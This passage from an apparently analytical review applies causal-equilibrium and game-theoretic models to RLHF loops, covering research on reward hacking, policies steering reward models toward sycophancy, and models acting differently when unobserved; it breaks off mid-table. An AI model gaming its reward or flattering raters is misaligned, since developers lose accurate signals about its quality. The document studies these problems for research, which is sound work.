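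Clusters with several variables limit the method further. In the headers example, the share of answers with headers and the reward model's score gap are in the same cluster, so the graph's guarantee covers only interventions that fix both. To predict the effect of fixing only the share, a team has to go back to the two equations and decide which one to replace. The more closely the parts of a training loop depend on one another, the larger the clusters will be and the less we can predict from the graph alone.

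All these predictions assume that the equations in each cluster have exactly one solution for its variables, before and after the intervention. A physical system must also converge to that solution. An ordinary tub on the Moon would fail this condition because it would overflow long before the water was 180 cm deep. Some chemical reactions fail it because their equilibrium depends on the initial amounts of each substance, so the equilibrium equations need additional constraints.

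Removing the equations from a causal ordering graph leaves a Markov ordering graph, which contains only variables. For the bathtub, this is the four-arrow graph that failed to predict the effect of the hose. It correctly describes which quantities are statistically independent. Across many settled tubs, for example, once the outflow is known, also knowing the inflow doesn't help predict the depth. Causal-discovery software would therefore recover this graph from settled data. But it would be a mistake to assume that the graph also shows the effect of clamping each variable.

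### Perfect adaptation

The outflow's brief response to a wider drain is an example of what Blom and Mooij call perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. In the headers example, adaptation was only partial, because the penalty still had some effect after the raters had adapted.

Perfect adaptation can make a real cause look irrelevant. If the taps and drains of a thousand settled tubs varied independently, drain size would be unrelated to outflow. An analyst could correctly conclude that changing the drain will not change the long-run outflow. But it would be wrong to conclude that the drain has no effect on outflow at all, since widening it would release extra water over the next minute.

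Blom and Mooij show how to detect perfect adaptation without running a simulation. They draw one causal ordering graph for the moving system and another for the settled one. A variable adapts perfectly if a path leads to it from the disturbance in the first graph but not in the second. For the tub, the first graph has an arrow from the drain to the outflow, but no path connects them in the second.

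The same feedback can lead software to reverse a causal arrow. Blom and Mooij show this with a simple algorithm called Local Causal Discovery. It looks for three variables, C, X and Y, where X is known not to cause C. If C is related to X, X is related to Y, and C and Y are independent once X is known, the algorithm infers that X causes Y. In settled tubs, drain size, pressure and depth meet these conditions if the liquid's density varies a little from tub to tub, so the algorithm would infer that pressure causes depth. But raising the depth with a hose raises the pressure, so the arrow should run from depth to pressure.

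Blom and Mooij argue that this is common in systems with perfectly adapting feedback. They built a model of a protein signalling pathway in cells and tested its predictions in simulations and on real measurements. They suggest that perfect adaptation may explain why causal-discovery algorithms sometimes disagree with the networks biologists have agreed on.

### Letting go as an action

In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger questions why clamping a variable and letting the system settle should give the same result in either order. The system can reach one resting state when the variable is clamped and another when it is left alone. With the hose, the depth rests at 40 cm because the float valve holds it there. Without the hose, it rests at 30 cm because the outflow matches the inflow from the tap. Different causes can operate in the two states, so Weinberger sees no paradox if the states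 have different graphs.

Weinberger then points out that the model of the free tub gives false predictions when someone installs the hose, and that the model of the tub with the hose, in which the tap has no effect on the outflow, gives false predictions when someone removes it. Only the free tub's model violates Dash and Druzdzel's manipulation postulate, because installing the hose clamps a variable and removing it does not. Weinberger attributes this difference to the notation, since causal modellers have a symbol for clamping a variable, do, but none for removing the clamp and letting the variable move, which Weinberger calls "letting go". In a dynamic model, equilibration represents letting go. Weinberger therefore rejects the postulate and treats each model as adequate for its own setup.

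A defender of the postulate might reply that removing a clamp is also an intervention, on some other variable. Weinberger answers that the clamped system's model would then violate the postulate too. That model comes from applying do to the dynamic model, which is the procedure Dash recommends, so the postulate would be self-defeating.

It is harder to show that the arrows in the free system's graph are causal. One arrow runs from outflow to pressure. Opening the tap changes the settled outflow, but only by first raising the depth and the pressure, so it doesn't cleanly test the effect of outflow on pressure. Weinberger admits a similar difficulty with the piston, where no physical action indisputably counts as intervening on the pressure. The proposed solution is to change the relationship between two variables and see which of them changes. In the tub, changing the drain size alters the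 relationship between outflow and pressure but not the settled outflow. The drain must therefore act on the pressure, so pressure is the effect. Weinberger accepts that this relies on treating a change in a relationship as equivalent to a change in a variable, and that a critic could dispute the equivalence.

The equilibrium graph also helps in choosing an intervention. It correctly shows that someone who wants a lasting increase in the tub's outflow should open the tap. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that they might widen the drain instead if they relied on the dynamic graph, where the drain is a direct cause of outflow. The dynamic graph is still needed to identify the variables that nobody should clamp. These are depth, pressure and outflow, because they form the feedback loop that brings the tub to equilibrium.

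### The Watt governor

The same reasoning changes what one takes a steam engine's control device to be for. An engine driving several looms slows down when a worker connects another loom, unless it gets more steam. The Watt governor adjusts the steam automatically. It has a spindle that turns with the engine and carries two weighted arms. The arms drop when the engine slows, opening a valve that admits more steam, and swing outward when it speeds up, closing the valve.

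Let L be the load, meaning the turning force with which the looms resist the engine, and let S be the turning force from the steam. The engine's speed ω changes at a rate proportional to S − L, so at rest S = L. A simple equation for the governor is

S = k(ωr − ω) + b

where ωr is a reference speed and k and b are constants. For illustration, take a reference speed of 100 revolutions per minute, k = 10 and b = 50. At a load of 50, the engine runs at 100. An extra loom that raises the load to 60 slows it to 99, and the steam force rises to 60.

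Textbooks usually describe the governor as a device that keeps an engine's speed constant. Weinberger objects that, by the textbooks' own equations, the speed falls slightly as the load grows. The governor needs this change in speed to move the valve. On this analysis, the governor matches the steam supply to the load. In the equilibrium graph, the load determines the steam force, which determines the angle of the arms, which determines the speed.

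Suppose someone now couples the engine to a large fixed-speed motor, which forces it to run at exactly 100. The arms stop moving and the steam force stays at 50 whatever the load, so when the load rises to 60, the motor has to supply the other 10. If we represent this by cutting the arrow into speed in the equilibrium graph, the arrow from load to steam remains, and we wrongly predict that the steam force still rises to 60. Weinberger concludes that using the load to control the steam requires leaving the speed alone, even though speed is what engineers say they are controlling. A car's cruise control does return to its set speed, because it also responds to accumulated past errors.

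In road planning, for example, adding a lane to a busy road often fails to reduce congestion, because easier driving attracts more drivers until the road is full again. Weinberger compares the road to the governor because traffic adjusts to match the demand for travel. Planners can therefore reduce congestion more effectively by reducing demand, such as by charging drivers at busy times.

### Surrogate metrics in AI training

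*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applied this argument to AI. Weinberger was almost certainly the speaker. The abstract names no speaker, but it uses the governor in the same way, and the programme of ICML's *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026) workshop, held in Seoul on 11 July, lists an untitled invited talk by Weinberger.

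A surrogate metric is a measurable stand-in for what developers care about, such as a reward model's score in place of an answer's real quality. Developers often judge a surrogate by how closely it correlates with the target. According to the talk, they should ask whether further improvements in the surrogate still produce matching improvements in the target. Once those matching improvements stop, there is no point in optimising the surrogate further.

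Suppose that five successive checkpoints of a policy have proxy rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gold rewards of 1, 2, 3, 3.2 and 3.0. The correlation is high, at 0.88, even though the third increase in proxy reward raised the gold reward only a fifth as much as each earlier one, and the fourth lowered it. A developer deciding whether to continue training needs to know about these last two steps, which the overall correlation hides.

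This framing is useful, but developers would still need to measure matching. In the example, the gold rewards were available at every checkpoint. In practice, developers use a surrogate because the target is expensive or impossible to measure. With the governor, the load acts directly on the engine, so any mismatch changes the speed at once. A frozen reward model gets no such correction, so the policy can keep raising its score indefinitely without any signal that the raters have stopped approving.

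### When nobody knows the setup

An analyst may have records from many settled tubs without knowing how the water behaves before it settles. The method of Mooij and colleagues requires labels that this analyst lacks. The analyst could use a causal ordering graph to predict mechanism changes, but only after finding the equations that hold at equilibrium and deciding which variables are set from outside. The equations alone are not enough to identify those variables, as the gas law showed.

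On Weinberger's view, some clamps will make the model inapplicable, but this analyst can't tell which ones from the equilibrium graph. Weinberger concedes that this is a practical limitation, and *Homeostasis and Causal Control* avoids it by starting from a known dynamic model.

The position also risks becoming impossible to refute if its defenders can explain every failed prediction by claiming that the action changed the setup. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, stress that a causal model makes predictions about the real world only once someone has determined which real actions correspond to which interventions in the model. With a dynamic model, Weinberger can do this in advance by listing the variables that must remain free, but records of the settled system alone don't provide such a list.

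The two defences differ more over what to call the graph than over what to predict. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij conclude that equilibrium graphs like the bathtub's "lack any obvious causal interpretation", a phrase Weinberger quotes and disputes. But given the full equations, both sides would predict an outflow of 16 with the hose and 12 after someone widens the drain. Both need information about the system before it settles to predict the effect of the hose, so neither refutes Dash's warning about using settled data alone. The equation-based defence does narrow that warning, because a team can do without the labels for mechanism changes, including most reward-model edits, if it knows the settled equations and the loop settles again.

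The analyst can learn more from a small experiment. Suppose the water in a tub rests at 30 cm, and a hidden float valve may be holding it there. If the analyst widens the drain from 4 to 6, the outflow jumps to 18 in either case. It then falls back to 12 if there is no valve and stays at 18 if there is one. This shows whether the tub has a valve now. To predict the effect of a planned change, the analyst must also know whether the change will install or remove a valve.

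The experiment works only if the analyst waits long enough. In *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) show how the timing of measurements can change the conclusion. In one of their examples, a simulated tumour grows towards a maximum size, and a treatment on day 10 removes 60% of it, which sets its growth back by ten days. At the growth rate they use, the treated tumour would be less than 2% smaller than an untreated one by day 40. A trial would therefore show a large effect if it ended on day 15 but almost none if it ended on day 60.

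Steele and colleagues propose a new definition of "no effect" for such cases. An intervention has no effect on a system's dynamics if the original system could have followed the same course from a different starting state or time. Removing part of the tumour has no effect in this sense. Lowering the maximum size the tumour can reach does have an effect, because the tumour then follows a course that was impossible before.

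By this definition, tipping a bucket of water into the bathtub does not change its dynamics, but widening the drain does, even though the outflow returns to 12. The wider drain only makes the outflow return faster. With the original drain and the tub filled to 45 cm, the outflow would also start at 18 and fall back to 12, but it would take one and a half times as long. A change to the dynamics therefore need not have a lasting effect on the quantity of interest. Conversely, Steele and colleagues note that a single push can move some systems to a different resting point without changing their dynamics. They do not address how to estimate these effects from data.

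Records of settled systems can also be misleading if the people who set up the systems chose several settings together. Suppose plumbers fit wider drains in houses where the taps run faster. Tubs with wider drains will then tend to have larger settled outflows, even though widening a drain does not change the settled outflow. The Markov ordering graph relies on the assumption that the outside influences are independent, which rules out such cases. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) drops this assumption. In its graphs, an arrow represents a cause, a plain line connects variables that reach equilibrium together, and a two-headed arrow connects variables that share a hidden influence.

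Teh and colleagues also provide an algorithm for choosing which measured variables to adjust for when estimating an effect. It can handle variables that the analyst must include or cannot practically measure, and they prove that it works under certain conditions, including that the graph is valid. An AI team that compares its own past runs may need such an adjustment, for example if its engineers raised β in the same runs where they switched to a larger reward model. The team would have to supply the graph, including which variables settle together and which settings may share a hidden cause.

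## The case for modelling how the other components respond

Widening a bathtub's drain changes the water's depth but not how depth determines pressure, so the effect can be predicted by altering one equation and keeping the others the same. In a system that contains decision-makers, the other equations may change too. A firm that learns of a new tax may start setting its prices by a different rule, and a retrained policy answers the same prompts differently. Game theorists therefore start with each participant's goals and predict the effect of a change by working out each participant's best choice in the new situation, given what the others choose.

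### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not use relationships estimated under one policy to predict the results of another, because people would change their decisions in response to the new policy and the relationships would shift. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high.

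Some illustrative numbers show the problem. Let unemployment, in per cent, be

u = 5 − 0.5(i − e)

where i is inflation and e is the inflation that people expect. For years inflation fluctuates around 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who plots the records finds the line u = 6 − 0.5i, and advises the government that holding inflation at 6% would cut unemployment to 3%. At first it does. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%.

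The economist's line fitted every year in the records. It failed because it had no term for expectations, which had never changed. Lucas proposed modelling what people want and know, then recalculating their decisions under the new policy. This works only if the model of people's motives is right and the new policy does not change those motives.

AI developers have one advantage over economists, which is that they write the training objectives themselves and can look them up. They can't look up the motives of raters and users. They also face a general hazard of the kind Lucas described, because a measure that tracks bad behavior can stop tracking it once training rewards the model for scoring well on it.

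### Changes that agents can and cannot adapt to

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds decision-makers to causal graphs. A causal game contains chance variables, decisions, and utilities that measure how well each agent does. A decision has no rule until an agent chooses one. A second layer of the graph has a node for the rule behind each variable, and an arrow from one rule to another means that an agent would revise the second if the first changed. Standard causal models have no such arrows because they assume that changing one rule does not change the others.

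The modeller must also say how agents choose their rules. The usual assumption is that each agent plays a best response, which is the rule with the highest expected utility given everyone else's rules. When every agent does this, the game is in a Nash equilibrium. The framework also allows for agents whose rules are only close to the best.

A post-policy intervention takes effect after agents have chosen their rules, so they cannot adapt to it. To predict its effect, the modeller solves the original game and then alters the outcome. This corresponds closely to predicting the effect with the other components held fixed. Agents learn about a pre-policy intervention before they choose their rules, so they can adapt to it. The modeller therefore alters the game before solving it, which corresponds closely to predicting the effect after the other components have adapted.

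Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market based on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm can see only whether a worker went to university. Any worker gains 5 from getting a job. A hard-working person loses 1 by going to university, and a lazy person loses 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working person, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

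In one equilibrium, lazy workers never go to university and hard-working ones go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others. A hard-working person then gets 4 on average with or without a degree. A lazy person gets 4 on average without one and would get 3 with one. A third of the non-graduates are hard-working, so the firm does equally well by hiring or rejecting them. Nobody can do better by changing what they do.

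Now suppose the government fills university places by lottery, sending half the workers of each type. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its hiring rule. Workers get jobs 90% of the time, which is worth 4.5, and pay an average of 0.75 for university, so their average payoff falls to 3.75. If the firm does know, it stops treating a degree as evidence of hard work. Hiring a random worker gains it 0.5 on average and rejecting one loses it 0.5, so it hires everyone, and the workers' average payoff rises to 4.25, which is higher than before the lottery.

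The game has other equilibria. In one, nobody goes to university, the firm hires everybody, and workers get 5. In another, everybody goes and the average is 3.5. The announced lottery leads to an average of 4.25 whichever equilibrium the game starts in, so it lowers the workers' average by 0.75 in the first case and raises it by 0.75 in the second. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer such a question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium. Knowing every agent's goals is not enough to narrow the set. Records of the settled system can help, because they show which equilibrium it was in before the change.

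### Which parts of a training loop adapt

To use this distinction on a training loop, an engineer has to decide which parts count as agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences. A trained policy with frozen parameters usually fails this test because it keeps responding as before, but the training process that produced it passes. A later training run can therefore adapt to an edit to the reward model.

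The test also shows how to measure the effect of a change with and without adaptation. To include adaptation, the experimenter keeps the change in place through every episode of training and measures the effect once learning has converged. To exclude it, the experimenter makes the change in a single episode after convergence, when there is no time left to learn from it.

A component can also adapt to a change that doesn't directly affect its objective. In actor–critic training, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is only to choose actions the critic rates highly, so if the environment changes and the critic stays fixed, that objective doesn't require the actor to act differently. But the critic will learn new predictions, and the actor will then adapt to them. Kenton and colleagues show that an analyst who modelled the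 critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its environment.

How developers built a component can matter as much as what it optimises. One proposal for a safer recommender system was to train it on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that the recommender would gain nothing from changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often fit such user models to past clicks. When people then react differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks change, and the recommender adapts to the new reactions after all. The original diagram of the proposal did not show how the developers had obtained the user model.

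Hammond and colleagues considered changes that either all agents see or none do. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the method to changes that only some agents see. They order the changes so that each agent's view of the game matches the real game at some stage. At each stage they find an equilibrium, fix the decision rules of the agents who will see no further changes, and apply the next changes.

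Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, so both confess and serve four years between them. The authorities then decide to free both prisoners if both stay silent, but tell only Alice. To Alice, mutual silence now looks like a second equilibrium. If she picks between silence and confession at random, and Bob confesses as before, the expected total rises to four and a half years. The more generous outcome leaves the prisoners worse off in total because only Alice could respond to it.

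A training loop often has this uneven structure. Suppose a team adds a penalty on headers. The policy's training responds to the new scores at once. The raters will notice that headers have become rarer, but they'll know about the penalty only if the team mentions it, and users may know nothing about it. The method of Mishra and colleagues can represent these differences, but the calculation is generally intractable for large games, and the result depends on how agents are assumed to choose between equally good options, as with Alice's coin toss.

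### The policy as leader and the reward model as follower

Sometimes one player can gain by committing to a choice before the other moves. In another of Mishra and colleagues' examples, the first player has an option that is better whatever the second player does. Both know this, and the first player gets a payoff of 2. If the first player publicly commits to the worse option, the second player's best reply changes, and the first player gets 3. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the first player is the leader and the second is the follower.

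Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy in iterated RLHF as the leader, because its responses become the data for the next reward model. The reward model is the follower. Developers refit its parameters φ to minimise its prediction loss L, given the policy's parameters θ. This description suits loops in which developers train the reward model nearly to convergence before each policy update.

To the ordinary policy gradient, the total gradient of the objective J adds the effect of the reward model's adapting, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term. Written out, the total is

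∂J/∂θ − (∂J/∂φ) · [∂²L/∂φ²]⁻¹ · (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)

In the second part, the last factor measures how a small change in the policy alters the gradient of the reward model's training loss. The bracket converts that change in the gradient into a change in the reward model's parameters, which is small where the loss curves steeply. The first factor gives the effect of that parameter change on the policy's score.

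Suppose answers differ only in their length y, in hundreds of words. Raters value an answer at 4y − y², which is highest at 200 words. The reward model can only give scores proportional to length, r = wy. The policy receives a penalty of 0.1y² for departing from the reference policy. With w frozen, the policy does best at y = 5w. Refitting the reward model to answers of length y gives w = 4 − y. If the policy and reward model both adjust in small steps, the loop settles where both equations hold, with w at 0.67 and answers of 333 words. Raters value these answers at 2.2, compared with 4 for 200-word answers.

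At that point the ordinary policy gradient is zero, so standard training leaves the length unchanged. The steering term is −3.33. Shorter answers would lead to a higher w at the next refit. Training on both terms would shorten the answers to 182 words, which raters value at almost 4.

Standard algorithms leave out the steering term because they treat the reward model as fixed while they update the policy. This is correct for a single round of RLHF, since nobody refits the reward model afterwards, but it is an approximation in a repeated loop. Improving on it takes a lot of computation, because the bracket in the formula is the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. The steering term also depends on how raters will judge responses they haven't yet seen.

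An engineer can use the same reasoning to forecast the effect of an edit without changing how anyone trains the policy. Suppose the team subtracts 0.3 from the score for every hundred words. If the reward model stayed frozen, answers would shrink from 333 words to 183. Once it refits, they rise again to 308. The forecast depends on describing the rules that the parts of the loop actually follow, which are simpler than those of game theory's ideal players. An engineer who assumed that the policy anticipates the refitting would calculate a starting length of 182 words and predict a drop of 14, when the actual drop is 25.

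### Whether foresight improves the result

Gauthier and colleagues mainly want to improve the loop. They argue that standard training leads to "alignment collapse". The policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates. By the time refitting corrects those errors, the policy has moved to other responses that the reward model also scores wrongly. A policy trained on the total gradient would avoid overrated responses, because their scores would fall at the next refit.

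Gauthier and colleagues show that the steering term in effect adds a bonus to a response's reward if training the reward model on that response would raise the scores of the policy's outputs in general, and a penalty if it would lower them. This does not obviously favour good answers. If raters give numerical ratings and the reward model includes a freely adjustable constant, a least-squares fit makes the average score equal the average true value of the policy's responses. Maximising the score after refitting then means maximising true value, less the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so this guarantee no longer holds, and a policy might gain by raising the reward model's scores across the board. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy, telling raters what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for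 a policy that can steer its reward model into overrating it. They do not prove in general that foresight improves alignment, and rely on a simple linear case and on experiments.

Their practical method, foresighted policy optimisation, simplifies the term considerably. It drops the inverse matrix and counts only a response's effect on its own future score. For numerical ratings, the adjustment to the reward is

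−γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where U is the response's true value, γ sets the strength, and the last factor measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. Take one response that scores 3 but is worth 2, and another that scores 2 but is worth 3. If γ · ‖∇r‖² is 0.75 for both, their adjusted rewards are 2.25 and 2.75, and the better response now comes out ahead.

Developers don't normally know U, so a second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If a response's score has just fallen, the reward model had probably overrated it.

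### The toy experiments

In the simplest experiment, a response is a list of 50 numbers, and only the first three matter to people. The true value is highest when all three equal 2. The reward model is linear and starts out nearly right, with weights close to 1 on those three numbers and small random weights on the rest. Over 300 rounds of standard training, the policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant numbers, and the true value fell while the reward model's scores stayed high. With the adjustment, the policy ended close to the ideal. Gauthier and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version where the policy responds perfectly in every round, standard training converges under certain conditions to a point past the best one it could have reached.

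A second experiment ran for 4,000 rounds and used a small neural network with two layers of 32 units as the reward model. Standard training approached the ideal response and then drifted away from it. The adjusted version converged close to it on average across five random seeds.

In both experiments, the adjustment used the true value of each response, which standard training did not use when updating the policy. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of predicting how the other components will react from the benefit of having better information. A fairer baseline would add the same information to standard training, for instance by using it to correct the reward model's errors directly.

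The capacity of the reward model mattered a great deal. When Gauthier and colleagues widened its layers from 32 units to 256, collapse largely disappeared under standard training. Keeping every past sample, instead of the latest 50, also let standard training approach the ideal, but enlarging the store of samples from 1 to 500 did not help consistently. This fits the formula, in which the adjustment is proportional to the reward model's error. If the reward model is accurate for every response within the policy's reach, there is nothing to adjust. Standard training may therefore lose little when the reward model is large and the team keeps a full history of preferences, but it is more of a concern with a small reward model and only recent data.

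### The test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. At each of 500 training steps, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt and trained on the answer with the highest score, with or without the adjustment. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B replaced human raters. The first version of the adjustment used this "oracle" to choose among the answers, but the lookahead version did not.

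The trained models then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common falsehoods. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being told which method had produced them.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First method's win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle access vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
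| Lookahead vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Oracle access vs lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is more relevant because real developers have no oracle to consult for every candidate answer, but it is also much weaker. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and the reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided; the two-sided value is 0.057. Each method was trained only once, with the same random seed, so the test accounts for variation between questions but not between runs. The lookahead estimate itself worked well, correctly identifying whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer for 93% of the candidates.

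The larger gain with oracle access may also have come from keeping the policy close to its starting point. The oracle scored an answer by how probable its text was under the frozen Llama model, and the policy had started as the same model, so favouring high-scoring answers held the policy near that start, much as a KL penalty would. Gauthier and colleagues did not include the untrained starting model in their comparisons, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The judge's instructions to penalise confident false statements may also have contributed, since in several of the published examples the model trained with oracle access avoided a falsehood by declining to answer.

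The experiments are small, and Gauthier and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. All the training ran on a laptop, and the language-model test took about ten hours, including the judging. They found no sign that the method harmed general ability, as all three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Another reason for doubt is that the formula for the steering term assumes strong convexity, meaning that the reward model's loss curves upward in every direction, like a bowl. Each policy then has exactly one best reward model, which changes smoothly as the policy changes. Large neural networks do not satisfy this assumption, and neither did the small one in the toy experiment. Gauthier and colleagues checked the small network at 81 points during training, and its loss curved downward in at least one direction every time.

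They then compared the adjustment calculated with the full curvature matrix with the simplified version that omits it. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This supports the simplification, but both calculations derive from a formula whose assumption had failed, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts how the reward model will change. A direct test would be to change the policy slightly, refit the reward model several times from different starting points, and compare its scores with the predicted ones.

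The language-model test mostly avoided this difficulty because only the final layer of its reward model was trained, and fitting a linear layer to pairwise preferences is a convex problem. Freezing the other layers also limited the reward model's capacity, and the toy experiments found the most collapse when capacity was low. The test therefore provides little evidence about loops in which the whole reward model is trained.

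### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that some of it is unavoidable, because it is the model's best response to any evaluation that leaves something out. Teams, by contrast, often treat each case as a fault to repair. Wang and Huang adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees with several tasks shift their effort toward the ones their employer can measure.

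In the model, an answer has N qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The AI model divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. Let w be the true importance of a quality and r its weight in the evaluation. The AI model behaves as if a covered quality had the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w

and an uncovered quality only (1 − λ)w. Here λ measures how far the evaluation drives behavior, as opposed to preferences that the model has internalised. Wang and Huang prove that, whenever λ is between 0 and 1, uncovered qualities get too little effort and the overall result falls short of the best possible.

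This implies that extending an evaluation to cover one more quality can worsen the qualities it still omits. Suppose three qualities are equally important, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.5. The evaluation weights each quality it covers by its true importance. If it covers only the first quality, that one receives 67% of the effort and the others 17% each. If the team extends the evaluation to the second, the first two get 44% each and the third drops to 11%. The third quality gets worse, although the answers improve overall.

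Wang and Huang also propose an index that developers could calculate before deployment, the ratio of the AI model's effective weight on a quality to that quality's true weight. They state that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever the evaluation overweights it, but this doesn't follow, because the qualities compete for the same budget. If the evaluation gives the first quality a weight of 1.2 and the second a weight of 3, against a true importance of 1 for each, the first gets 22% of the effort, less than its ideal third. To predict whether a quality will get too much or too little effort, developers would need to compare all the qualities.

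A further result concerns how developers should combine two remedies. Wang and Huang say that wider evaluation and better-internalised preferences are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. They support this with an intuition, not a proof. Writing ℒ for the value lost to reward hacking and κ for the share of qualities that the evaluation misses, they express the claim as

∂²ℒ/∂κ∂λ > 0

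According to this inequality, a gap in the evaluation does more damage when λ is high. Closing the gap therefore helps a team less if its model has already internalised good preferences. That would make the two remedies substitutes, the opposite of what Wang and Huang conclude.

The square-root example can be extended to any number of equally important qualities. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the best achievable value:

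| λ | Nothing covered | 20% covered | 50% covered | 80% covered | Everything covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 0 |

Raising coverage from 50% to 80% reduces the loss by about 10 points when λ is 0.8 but only 0.3 points when it is 0.2, so in this range the remedies are substitutes. At very low coverage the pattern reverses, and raising coverage increases the loss, especially when λ is high. The loss is zero when the evaluation covers nothing, because the AI model always uses its whole effort budget and, with no evaluation, allocates it exactly according to its internalised preferences.

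The same feature weakens a claim about AI agents that use tools. Wang and Huang argue that pairs of tools create new qualities faster than teams can evaluate them. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 qualities and twenty give at least 210. They conclude that reward hacking grows without limit as coverage shrinks toward zero. In the square-root example, however, the loss eventually shrinks toward zero as coverage does. Their conclusion might still hold for real agents, but it needs a further assumption, such as that a model makes less effort when nobody evaluates it.

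Experiments could settle both questions. For tools, Wang and Huang propose giving the same base model toolsets of different sizes and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. For the two remedies, a team could train four copies of one base model, combining narrow or wide evaluation with weak or strong preference training. Trusted raters would judge all four on every quality that matters, including those no evaluation had covered. The remedies are complements if wider evaluation helps more after strong preference training, and substitutes if it helps less. The team would also need to estimate λ, which Wang and Huang suggest doing by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation. That comparison is informative only if the model can't tell that the team is still watching.

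## The case for forecasting from samples of the current policy

Working out how the policy and the reward model respond to each other requires a model of both, but a team planning a single edit may need less. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether samples of the current policy, scored before and after the edit, are enough to forecast what training will do. They kept the new reward model fixed during every run, so they forecast the effect of an edit when the rest of the loop doesn't change.

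### The covariance forecast

Let f be anything one can measure in a response, such as its number of headers, and let Δr be the response's score under the new reward model minus its score under the old one. The forecast for the change in the policy's average f is

Δf ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr)

The covariance is positive if responses with more headers than usual tend to gain more score than usual, and negative if they tend to gain less. The factor κ measures how far training moves the policy.

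The covariance has to be calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged, because only reward differences between responses to the same prompt affect training. If the new reward model raised the scores of all coding answers equally, and coding answers contain many lists, calculating the covariance across all prompts would lead to a wrong forecast of more lists.

Wang and colleagues derive the formula in two ways, which give different values of κ. The first assumes that the policy reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective both before and after the edit. The edit then multiplies each response's probability by a further exp(Δr/β). For a small edit this is about 1 + Δr/β. Once the probabilities add up to one again, the probability of response y has changed by

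π(y) · (Δr(y) − average Δr) / β

Multiplying by f(y) and adding up over all responses gives Cov(f, Δr) / β, so κ is 1/β.

The second derivation makes no assumption about where training ends. Suppose each training step multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηA), where A is the response's score minus the average score for that prompt and η is a learning rate. The same algebra shows that one step changes the average of f by about η · Cov(f, r). This change is η · Cov(f, r_new) under the new reward model and η · Cov(f, r_old) under the old one, a difference of η · Cov(f, Δr). While the policy is still close to its starting point, these differences add up, so after n steps κ is about nη and does not depend on β.

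A team can therefore forecast the direction of each change, and which features will change most, without knowing whether its policy is near equilibrium. It needs κ only to forecast the sizes of the changes.

The second derivation has a counterpart in evolutionary biology. In 1970 George Price showed that selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for language models. They replace reproductive success with ω, the ratio of a response's probability after a training step to its probability before. For a fixed measure f of the trait, the change in its average is exactly Cov(f, ω). They then trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. The sum of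 these covariances closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. But ω is known only after the step. To make a forecast, Wang and colleagues replace it with the change in reward, which is available beforehand but makes the formula approximate.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

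### An example with four answers

Suppose a team retrains its reward model to give headers less credit, samples four answers to one prompt, and scores them with both versions:

| Answer | Headers | Words | Old score | New score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
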